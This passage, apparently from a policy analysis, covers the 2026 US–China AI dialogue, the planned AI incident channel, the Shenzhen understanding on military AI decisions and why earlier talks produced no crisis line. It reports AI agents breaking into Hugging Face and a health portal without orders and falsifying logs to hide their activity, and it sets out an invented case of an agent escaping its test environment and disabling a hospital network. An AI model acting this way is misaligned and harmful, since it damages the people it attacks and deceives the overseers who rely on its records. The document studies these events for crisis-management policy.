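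Bessent's subject also left out accidents. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote on May 12 that a malfunctioning AI system could be mistaken for a deliberate attack. A protocol for keeping models out of the wrong hands would not help in that case, because nobody has stolen or misused the model and its owner may be a respectable company or a government. Two months later, AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI hacked another company without anyone ordering it.

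### How much to ask of the talks

People outside government disagreed about what the dialogue should aim for. Triolo hoped for a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American systems. MacCarthy and Schonander considered both goals too ambitious. They recommended regular meetings where technical experts would compare ways of testing models and reducing risks, without negotiating.

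Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) just before the summit, also wanted to begin with testing. He compared it to crash-testing cars before selling them, but noted that AI tests were immature in both countries and that a model can change after release. Officials could, for example, share how to run a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave.

Such exchanges would help a crisis channel because officials who have compared test results are more likely to understand a warning about a particular model. But they would not establish when to send the warning. MacCarthy and Schonander address this with a possible commitment to make contact between meetings if something urgent happens. Without this modest commitment, their proposal would be only a dialogue.

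Several Chinese scholars wanted more than this. Xiao proposed joint or parallel exercises and ways of communicating about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning among suitable subjects. The Chinese delegation in Geneva had treated runaway AI as an academic worry, but scholars at two leading universities were now suggesting procedures for it. They were not negotiators, however, and Cai wrote on May 14 that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". On the same day, Bessent spoke on television of spreading American best practices and values.

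Support in Washington was uncertain too, although Bessent had the president's permission to begin talks. Semafor found senators divided, but not strictly along party lines. Some were open to a dialogue, while others were convinced it could backfire. Shortly before the summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said there was "almost no support" among policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

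### Four months without a meeting

Bessent's four to eight weeks ran out in July. In the meantime, the US government had restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, which Anthropic had released on June 9. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users. Trump also signed an executive order on how AI companies and the government should manage the risks of new models. MacCarthy and Schonander thought the order gave American negotiators something to present to China, but that the quarrel over Fable 5 had damaged their case for stable rules at home.

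The two governments then aimed to meet in September, before Xi's planned visit to the United States on the 24th. Bessent was still expected to lead the American side. According to *US and China Set for September AI Talks Amid Security Tensions*, officials had yet to settle the agenda, the place or which agencies would attend. Negotiators had faced much the same questions after Woodside.

A week before Xi's visit to Washington, Scott Kennedy of CSIS thought a preparatory meeting was "entirely unlikely". The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that Trump's advisers still disagreed about whether to negotiate with China, and that senior officials doubted they could verify or enforce any agreement. That week, Trump was calling worries about AI a "hoax". Beijing seemed more willing to negotiate, at least in public. Kyle Chan of the Brookings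 Institution noted that Xi had named technological loss of control as a risk in a prominent speech in July. But Daniel Remler, who had been in Geneva, warned that Chinese leaders might fear an uncontrollable AI and still not want to negotiate about it, particularly while they believed they were behind.

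## The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026, and the Shenzhen summit

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to Voice of America, a US government broadcaster. In September, Washington proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. By September 26, both governments had announced they would set up a channel. They have disclosed very little about how it will work.

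### Bessent and He Lifeng in New York

Treasury Secretary Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads Beijing's side in trade talks, in New York on September 20 for a preparatory meeting that Scott Kennedy of CSIS had thought unlikely. Bessent then told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and that the two sides might meet again in two months. He said the United States had proposed a notification system but did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

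The idea seems to have been mainly American. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent focused on creating the channel during these meetings. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, based on a Reuters story, reports that both sides proposed the notification system for the two presidents to discuss, but that China's enthusiasm for it was unclear. Both accounts can be right if Bessent took the proposal to He, who agreed to pass it upwards.

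Tom's Hardware describes two kinds of notice that the system might carry. One government could warn the other that it had detected a rogue AI system somewhere in the world. It could also tell the other that an autonomous system had done something that might look like an attack. The second kind is close to a message about an action's origin and intent, which no existing US–China crisis line was designed to carry.

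On September 8, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with "Chinese government awareness". That went further than the White House's accusation in April. China called the charge groundless but still sent He to New York, although it had suspended other talks with Washington in 2022 and 2024 because of disputes over Taiwan. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told The Straits Times that he considered the meeting a success because both sides had committed to continuing the talks. Chen thought they could discuss distillation and the use of AI in weapons later, once they trusted each other more.

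China's commerce ministry went further, describing the September talks as the first session of the new dialogue. In a September 28 statement, carried in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, it said the two sides had exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI. By that account, this was the first official US–China session on AI since Geneva, 28 months earlier. It was part of a round of trade consultations in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23, where officials also discussed tariffs and farm goods.

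### The American and Chinese texts

Trump received Xi at the White House on Thursday, September 24. On Friday afternoon, as the visit ended, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) still described a summit without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the fact sheet's passage on AI, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the same sentences.

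China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list on Saturday, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh item covers both the dialogue and the incident channel. Xinhua, the state news agency, also reported both in an urgent bulletin, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| Matter | White House, September 25 | Chinese foreign ministry, September 26 |
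|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The countries "agreed to establish" one "for SI incidents" | They "agree to establish" one "for AI incidents" |
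| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |

The two governments probably agreed on this wording, since the English sentences are almost the same apart from names and tenses. After Woodside and Geneva, each side had described the talks in its own way, and in May 2026 Bessent and the Chinese spokesperson had described different undertakings. The September texts were published separately and neither side signed them. But, as with the Lima clause, a Chinese official could not disown the channel without contradicting his own ministry.

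This was also the first time both governments had committed in writing to something meant for AI emergencies. They listed the channel separately from the dialogue, which could matter if relations worsen, because a working channel might outlast the meetings. For now, though, the separation offers little protection. The White House treated the dialogue as already existing and the channel as something still to set up, and the officials who run the dialogue would presumably have to write the channel's rules.

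Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. A Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected the wording, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The name could cause trouble in drafting because many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and an "SI incident" in that sense would exclude everything that happened in the summer of 2026. The White House evidently means something wider, since it applies the term to "the applicable emerging technologies", but the two governments will have to define which systems the channel covers.

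The Chinese statement ends with a separate agreement by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Tulsa Today's reprint of the American text does not include this agreement. If the militaries sign the memorandum, an incident with an AI-guided weapon might fall under the memorandum, the incident channel or both, and officers would need to know in advance which to use.

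### An AI dialogue under the trade talks

According to the commerce ministry, the dialogue is part of the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, led by He Lifeng and Bessent. This ended speculation about whom Beijing would choose. He Lifeng ranks well above Yang Tao, the foreign ministry director-general who led the Chinese side in Geneva, and Bessent ranks above both Americans who led the US side there. Either man can take a proposal directly to his president, while the Geneva delegations had to go through several layers of superiors.

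The arrangement may also make the dialogue harder to neglect. The trade teams keep meeting because they have deadlines and money at stake, whereas the Biden-era AI talks had no schedule and took place only when someone arranged them. But if the trade talks broke down, the AI dialogue could end too. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months.

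Neither man's staff has an obvious reason to know much about AI agents. That is tolerable for a dialogue, because each side can bring specialists, but it is a problem for a channel that may have to carry a technical warning at night. The ministry listed the channel among the results of the trade round, but did not make clear in its statement whether trade officials would operate it.

### What is public about the channel

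Bessent described the channel again on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that the two governments were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but a Reuters report on his prepared remarks, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), gives the same substance. The speech added a few descriptive words to the September texts. The table shows what was known after it.

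| Part of the channel | Announced | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points | A "direct" link between the two governments | Which office on each side sends and receives |
| Triggers | "Incidents" in September, "serious incidents" in November | What makes an incident serious, and who decides |
| Message content | A warning | Which facts the warning must include |
| Technical link | Nothing beyond "direct" | Voice or text, hours of operation, any fallback |
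| Staff | Nothing | Who assesses a message and whom they can reach |
| Reply | Nothing | Whether the other side must acknowledge a message, and how fast |
| Start date | None | Whether testing comes first |

Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notifications each side would give. In a speech six weeks later, Bessent slightly clarified the first point but not the second.

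Bessent also spoke only of warnings. A warning is useful when a government knows that a system from its own country has caused trouble, but a government facing an attack of unknown origin needs to ask questions and get answers. The phrase "bilateral communication channel" in the September texts is broad enough to cover both, but an arrangement for warnings alone would be closer to a notification agreement than to a crisis channel. It would also be a weak notification agreement, because by these accounts each side will be able to warn the other but neither has accepted a duty to do so.

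Bessent's idea of the talks had changed since May, when he described a protocol for keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, which left out accidents. In his November speech, he spoke of protecting both countries against shared risks and of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He gave no reason for the change, but the most likely one is the summer's incidents, in which American AI agents caused harm that nobody had ordered.

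### Which incidents should count

The hardest part of the channel to draft is probably the trigger for sending a notice. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested to VOA that a government send one when an autonomous AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That test would be fairly easy to apply. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shut down a hospital.

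These proposals would give different results for the incidents of 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test, since agents entered a company's systems without permission, but probably not Chan's unless somebody could show large losses. The breach of the Australian health portal would not clearly meet either test as stated, because Triolo refers to resources in the United States or China and the breach as reported involved no physical damage. It would count only under something like the first kind of notice Tom's Hardware describes, a warning of a rogue system anywhere in the world.

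A low threshold has drawbacks. Unauthorised access is common on the internet, and if agents become common too, each government could receive so many notices about minor break-ins that it stops reading them carefully. Companies would also resist having their failures reported to a rival power. A channel reserved for disasters, however, might go unused for years, and the people at either end would then be using it for the first time in an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, who write for the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, argue in the title of their article that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, and the experience of the Moscow hotline supports them.

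The two governments could combine the two thresholds by putting the kind of routine notices Triolo has in mind in writing and keeping urgent contact for the kind of harm Chan describes. The 2015 defence annex already distinguishes calls in normal times from calls in a crisis, so the idea would be familiar to both.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The two call for different messages. After an accident, the government of the country where the system was running has the information and an interest in sharing it, since silence might make the accident look like an attack. After a deliberate attack, the victim has to send the first message. If criminals were responsible, that message would amount to a request for help, much like the requests that the 2015 cybercrime arrangement was meant to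 speed up. If the victim suspected the other government, the message would be an accusation, and a denial would do little to resolve it.

So the channel is most likely to work for accidents. Even then, a government could falsely claim that an agent it had sent on purpose had escaped from a test, and the other side would have trouble disproving this without the developer's records. A few accurate notices about small incidents would make a later claim like this easier to judge.

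Sisson added that if an incident affected nuclear command-and-control systems or similarly critical infrastructure, word should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. Whoever received the warning would need to be able to recognise such a case and have permission to wake a superior. If Chinese officials stay silent in a crisis because they are waiting for instructions, a standing instruction to pass certain AI warnings up immediately would help more than a faster line.

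### What each government would need at home

A government can warn the other only if it knows about an incident, and private companies build and test most of the systems concerned. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

Without such rules, an American official could learn about an escaped agent from the newspapers, or from a Chinese official asking about it. Companies have reasons to delay reporting, because an early report might be wrong and would invite lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny either way. The two countries' reporting rules would not have to match, but a country with much looser rules would send fewer warnings, which the other might mistake for concealment. The Straits Times listed the lack of private-sector involvement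 among the reasons to doubt that the two governments would use the alert system effectively.

Reporting duties would also leave a gap for open models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones. A company that runs its model on its own computers can usually tell when an agent has misbehaved. But if somebody in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American bank, the developer may never find out, and the Chinese government would then have nothing to pass on. At most, it could help identify the model afterwards if asked, so a channel limited to warnings would be nearly useless in these cases.

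Triolo also thought the channel would need "some technical staff dedicated to this function", who might work in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. This would partly answer the objection to having trade officials run the channel, because people who test models can tell a plausible report from a confused one. But a testing institute is usually far below the president in the government hierarchy, so each government would need a quick route from the technical office to someone with authority. Nobody has publicly described such a route for China in particular.

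Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. A useful warning might have to state which company's agent was involved, how it got in and whether it was still running. Those details could also help the receiving government. A description of the break-in might reveal a flaw that other companies had not yet fixed, and details of the agent might show how capable an unreleased model was. American agencies had just accused Chinese firms of copying American models with Beijing's knowledge, and would hesitate to send such information. The first message could be shorter, saying only that an incident had occurred, that it was not deliberate, and whether the developer had stopped it. That would be enough to prevent the worst misreading, and technical staff could discuss the rest later.

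### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. He reasoned that the United States was ahead in AI but China was near enough to believe it could catch up, so China had little wish to accept limits and the United States had little wish to share. He still thought a dialogue could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence. His lower estimate in the autumn is more telling because he had earlier wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development.

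Trump's comments the day after the fact sheet supported McGuire's reading. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and accused the Chinese of wanting to stop American progress. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he was "not looking to open it up". Al Bayan quotes him as saying that he and Xi had talked about superintelligence at length, but also that they had not spent much time on it.

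This limits what officials can put into a message, but it doesn't rule out an incident channel, which neither slows AI development nor transfers technology. An administration that boasts about its lead over China will also dislike reporting American companies' accidents to Beijing. American companies were responsible for the best-known incidents of the summer, so Washington might well have more to report than Beijing at first.

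Beijing had its own reservations about the new arrangement. On September 28, a foreign journalist suggested to foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun that it was closer to the narrow American approach than to China's broader one. China had recently founded an international organisation for cooperation on AI and preferred to settle such questions among many countries. Guo did not dispute the comparison. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and said China was also willing to keep in touch with Washington through the dialogue, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* ("Does the AI mechanism lean towards the American approach?"). Beijing accepted the bilateral channel even though it had taken the same position on the UN in Geneva.

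Most of the outside experts wanted to start small, in line with MacCarthy and Schonander's July proposal for regular technical meetings. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit" and wanted each country to explain what it could do within its own system. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could support later cooperation.

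Their advice suits the dialogue better than the channel. Leaving things vague does no harm when two governments are exchanging views on risk, even for years, but a channel cannot work without a named office, however modest its purpose. Naming the office, agreeing on a first trigger for using it and sending a test message would be politically easier than comparing how the two governments test unreleased models, because none of these steps reveals anything about a company's technology.

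### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where China hosted the APEC leaders' summit on November 18 and 19. Before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the new dialogue. Afterwards he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on the role of people in military decisions that involve AI, a separate issue.

The two reports of his remarks differ slightly. In a second article, VOA reports an agreement that humans "must always be involved" in military decisions made using AI. *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*, in Brazil's Folha de Pernambuco, limits the agreement to important military decisions and adds that AI may not make them autonomously. The narrower version seems more likely, because armed forces make thousands of small decisions with the help of software and neither country would readily promise to involve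 a person in each one.

According to VOA, none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement, and neither report cites a Chinese official who confirmed it. Xi had said at the White House on September 24 that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. This makes it plausible that he accepted something similar in Shenzhen, but his White House remark was about AI in general and did not mention the armed forces.

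| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions using AI, or only the important ones |
| Role of people | "Human control" | Involvement or participation |
| AI named in the commitment | No, only in the sentences around it | Yes |
| Record | Both governments' published accounts, in matching words | An American official's television interview |

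The Shenzhen understanding is much broader than the nuclear clause agreed in Lima in 2024. It would presumably cover the choice of targets, the launch of conventional missiles and perhaps the judgement that an attack was under way, all of which the Lima clause left out. It also covers the conventional forces that would meet first in a crisis over Taiwan.

"Involvement" may give people a weaker role than "control", which suggests that a person can refuse and that the refusal counts. Like the wider Western formula of 2022, involvement is easier to satisfy, since approving a computer's recommendation within seconds might be enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who agreed with the principle, warned VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He said China's armed forces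 wanted AI so that they could decide faster than their opponents. That aim conflicts with any human involvement that takes time, and American forces have a similar aim. Liao also thought nobody had worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error started or prolonged a war, and said this should be done before terrible harm occurred.

The Shenzhen understanding also has lower standing than the Lima nuclear clause, because neither government put it in writing. In a dispute, a Chinese official or a successor to Bessent could say that Bessent had described a conversation loosely. The Lima clause took more than a year to negotiate, by Sullivan's account, so the presidents may have agreed on a principle in Shenzhen before their officials had any text for it. Bessent had listed human judgement among the subjects for the dialogue eight days before the summit opened, and the dialogue would be the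 natural place to draft a text. Until that happens, the Lima clause remains the firmer commitment, though it covers very little.

Bessent's other claims in the same interview will not make the talks easier. He said that any AI-based attack seen today came from Chinese models, and that these models were dangerous and had spread around the world. But the year's most prominent attack, on Hugging Face, came from agents built with an American company's models. If Bessent, who heads the American side, believes his claim, he may see the incident channel mainly as a way to complain to Beijing about its open models, even though the most pressing warnings so far would have had to come from Washington.

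Bessent, He Lifeng's counterpart, also defended the chip export controls on television, although his department does not run them. He ruled out changes to the policy on Nvidia's H200 chip and said that Beijing was making few requests for it while it tried to build its own supply chain. He argued that it made no sense to ban the sale of a chip if the buyer could rent the same one in a data centre outside China, and said that the US government had already limited such remote access.

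### The position in early December 2026

The dialogue has met at least once, if the September session counts, but reports from Shenzhen do not make clear whether it met again in November. The texts are also ambiguous about what was due. The Korea Times took the "next exchange" to be the meeting of the two presidents. If so, the governments kept their promise, since Bessent's account shows that the presidents discussed AI. But the Chinese commerce ministry had announced another session of the dialogue before the end of November, where VOA's experts expected officials to exchange information about recent incidents and safety practices. Bessent's account of an understanding on military decisions is not evidence that officials held that session.

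Those reports also give no sign that the incident channel has opened, and on November 10 Bessent was still describing it as under construction. It is not yet late compared with earlier lines. The defence telephone link took about five months from the ministers' agreement to the first test call, and the cybercrime hotline took about fifteen months from promise to launch. In both cases, however, the two sides named the ministries in charge early on, which they have not done publicly for the AI channel.

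In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and "we have to watch it". A channel for reporting accidents is compatible with that view, and the only new law it might require is one making companies report them.

The two presidents plan to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in December, which Trump is hosting at his golf club in Doral, near Miami. Reports of the plan do not mention AI. He Lifeng and Bessent could name the two offices and run a first test without waiting for the summit.

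## What the Biden-era talks lacked as a crisis channel, and why no line followed

The AI talks of 2023 and 2024 produced none of the six working parts of a crisis channel. The 2026 agreement has not publicly supplied any of them either, but it contains a written promise to build a channel, which Biden and Xi never made. Participants, former officials and scholars have offered seven main explanations for why the Biden-era talks did not lead to a crisis line. Trump and Xi agreed on a channel while some of the same obstacles remained, so a few of these explanations can now be tested.

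### The four episodes compared

In the table, "absent" means neither government announced the part and no participant has publicly claimed it existed. "Not public" means the governments have promised a channel that would need the part but have not disclosed what, if anything, they have decided about it.

| Part | Woodside, 2023 | Geneva, 2024 | Lima, 2024 | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact points | Absent | Absent, though each side met the other's lead officials | Absent | Not public |
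| Triggers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not public beyond "serious incidents" |
| Message content | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not public beyond a warning |
| Link that works at any hour | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not public beyond "direct" |
| Staff who can assess a message and reach leaders | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not public |
| Expectation of reply, with tests | Absent, except in Biden's account of calls between the presidents | Absent | Absent | Not public |
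| Promise to build a channel (not one of the six parts) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |

Some of the unpublished details of the 2026 agreement were still undecided. After the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. According to its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), this person said that time had been very short and that the two countries would take up specific problems in November. The post lists what they still had to settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report.

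Some press coverage went further than the American and Chinese texts of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the channel "nuclear-hotline-style" in its headline, but each text contains only one sentence about it. When Washington and Moscow signed their hotline agreement in 1963, they had already specified the circuits and the encoding machines.

### An invented case: the hospital network

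The following case is invented, although Kyle Chan of Brookings mentioned a similar accident to VOA. An American company is testing an AI agent that searches for security flaws. The agent gets out of its test environment, breaks into the network of a Chinese hospital group and disables it. Surgeons postpone operations and ambulances go elsewhere. Within hours, Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to servers in the United States but cannot tell whether anybody ordered it.

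Beijing would want to know who runs the agent, whether a person told it to attack the hospitals, and whether it is still active. The company could probably answer all of this, but the US government might not yet know that anything had happened.

| | June 2024 | June 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing's best route | Wang Yi to Sullivan, or Yang Tao to Chhabra | He Lifeng to Bessent, through the trade talks | He Lifeng to Bessent, as leaders of the AI dialogue |
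| Other routes | Embassies, the defence telephone link, the presidents | The same | The same |
| Agreed information for an AI incident | None | None | None published |
| Would Beijing believe it was an accident? | Probably not | Doubtful | More likely |

If Yang Tao of China's foreign ministry had needed to raise a question with Washington in June 2024, he would at least have known whom to contact. A month earlier, he had spent seven hours with the American delegation at a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council could have taken the question to Sullivan the same day. Someone at the White House would then have had to find the company involved and get the facts from it.

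The two sides had not agreed on what to ask or what to disclose. The 2015 defence annex covers only the arrangements for a call. To use the cybercrime hotline, Beijing would have had to send an ordinary request first, and the line would have worked only if both governments still staffed it.

The Americans would also have struggled to be believed. According to the American side, the Chinese delegation in Geneva had dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry. If American officials had said that an AI agent had attacked a hospital by itself, the explanation would have sounded like an excuse.

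By June 2025, Biden's White House staff had left, and the new administration does not seem to have named anyone to talk to China about AI. He Lifeng and Bessent were meeting about tariffs and could have passed on a message, but neither was responsible for AI. Beijing would have done better to use ordinary diplomatic channels, or a call between the presidents if the damage was bad enough.

As of December 2026, He and Bessent lead the AI dialogue as well as the trade talks. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in November that the two governments had set the next AI session for the 27th and that their teams had been preparing for it online and in person. Whether or not that session took place, some Chinese and American staff now have each other's contact details, which is useful but falls well short of a named office staffed around the clock.

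The military contacts are also working better than in 2022 and 2023. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3, and that the maritime consultations took place in Shanghai later that month. Those officers could pass on a question about the hospitals, but they mostly deal with ships and aircraft.

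Even if Bessent reached the company and told He that it was an accident, He would still need a reason to believe it. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel recalls the 2015 promise by both countries not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls it short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The company's records would be the obvious evidence, but they might be unreliable, since VOA reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

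The Hugging Face incident would also help the Americans, because Chinese officials now know that American AI agents have publicly been reported to attack a technology company without orders, and so have some reason to think it could happen again. In this example, Beijing's position is better in December 2026 than in June 2024 because its contacts are more senior and an accident is easier to believe, but the governments have published no procedure that would help.

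### What had changed by September 2026

The table lists the condition behind each of the seven explanations. If a condition still held when Trump and Xi agreed on a channel, it cannot by itself have ruled out such an agreement.

| Condition | 2023–24 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the talks | An exchange of views | An exchange of views and a system for notifying incidents |
| Leaders of the talks | Officials well below cabinet rank | A vice-premier and a cabinet secretary |
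| Chip export controls | In force | In force, with some sales licensed |
| US administration | Near its end | In its second year |
| China's record on crisis lines | Unanswered calls and suspended talks | The same record, but military contacts had resumed |
| Agreed definition of an AI incident | None | None published |
| Serious accidents involving AI agents | None widely known | The Hugging Face break-in and others |

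Among these conditions, the chip controls, the missing definition and China's record changed little. The others all changed, so a single agreement cannot show which of them mattered most. It also cannot show what makes a line work, since there is no sign that this one has opened.

### A mandate to exchange views

The simplest explanation is that Biden and Xi never asked their officials to build a crisis line. American officials had promised only an exchange of views, and a month after the Geneva talks, China-US Focus called the lack of decisions unsurprising. One American official cited in the South China Morning Post (2024) was open to "starting a channel", but for dialogue about the two countries' differences over AI and technology rather than for crises.

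This explanation fits all the official texts. It also makes it hard to say that China refused an AI crisis line in Geneva, because no public account mentions anyone proposing one there.

But the presidents chose the mandate and could have widened it. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi promised a cybercrime hotline when they set up the cybercrime dialogue. A year after Woodside, Biden and Xi also took up human control of nuclear weapons, a subject that neither readout of the Woodside summit had mentioned.

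The Japan Times reports that the officials in Geneva stressed their shared wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer, so they evidently had at least one kind of emergency in mind. The mandate explains why they left without a crisis line that day, but not why nobody extended the mandate in the following months.

### Who was in the room

MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations. Singer (2026) gives a similar account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writing that the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

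The official lists do not show a contrast between experts and politicians, and each delegation had roughly nine officials. Singer's other claim, that the two sides had expected different conversations, is more convincing because it matches the readouts from Woodside onwards and does not depend on who attended.

The 2026 agreement is further evidence that talks don't need engineers, at least to produce a promise. He Lifeng and Bessent probably understood less about AI agents than the people at the Geneva talks did, but they could go directly to their presidents.

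*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies, universities and specialised safety groups know most about the risks, while governments have the authority to make policy and manage a crisis. The 2024 talks mainly lacked authority. A channel run by trade officials could instead lack expertise when the first technical message arrives.

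The AI talks in Geneva had no declared military participant. This explains why they produced no military contact point, but it probably does not explain much else. At the arms control talks in November 2023, American officials with the right responsibilities did propose a crisis hotline, and they got no substantive reply. A defence ministry would also not be the natural place to ask about a hospital network.

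### Export controls

China protested against the controls at the Geneva meeting, and RSIS warned the following week that they were likely to remain a source of tension in any later talks. It added that Washington might extend them to AI software.

Xiao makes a Chinese version of the argument. She thinks the main obstacles to official talks are "less technical than political", and advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. She does not claim that the controls caused the failure in Geneva. She also criticises Beijing, which by September 2026 had not publicly set out an agenda or specific aims for the new talks.

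According to Singer, the United States also rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024, in which it would ease the controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. He thinks the United States should reject it again. If Chinese officials had hoped for such a deal, they had little left to gain in Geneva once the Americans had ruled it out.

There is strong evidence against this explanation, however. The controls were in force when Biden and Xi issued the Lima statement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept chip controls out of the September 2026 talks at which he proposed the system. China agreed to the channel within a week. In November, the presidents met in Shenzhen despite friction over new American curbs on AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes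 linger*, and Bessent came away describing an understanding on AI in military decisions. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts list the curbs among the issues that could still test the relationship.

MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, who wants tighter controls, believes even escalating them would not "preclude" cooperation on AI safety. The record since September supports that view so far.

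The controls may have been easier to set aside in 2026 because Washington had allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and China could press its complaints in regular trade talks. Kimmel recommends leaving the issue in those economic talks. But the AI dialogue is now part of them too, so the two issues will stay separate only if both sides continue to keep them apart.

So the controls probably took up much of the time in Geneva and gave China a reason to offer little, but they did not make an agreement impossible.

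### The change of administration

Sullivan blames the incoming Trump team for letting the dialogue lapse. RSIS had warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the talks altogether, which is in effect what happened.

The change of administration explains why there were no talks in 2025, but Biden's officials had already gone eight months between the Geneva meeting and Trump's return without holding a second session. Trump's government, not Biden's, eventually proposed the incident channel.

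The approaching election may have had an effect earlier, because it gave Chinese officials a reason to wait and see which administration would be answering the line. None of the Chinese scholars cited here says this. Xi's affirmation of the nuclear clause in Lima, alongside a president with two months left in office, is some evidence against it. But China lost nothing if the next administration ignored the clause, whereas a crisis line is useless unless the next administration staffs it.

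### China's wariness of crisis lines

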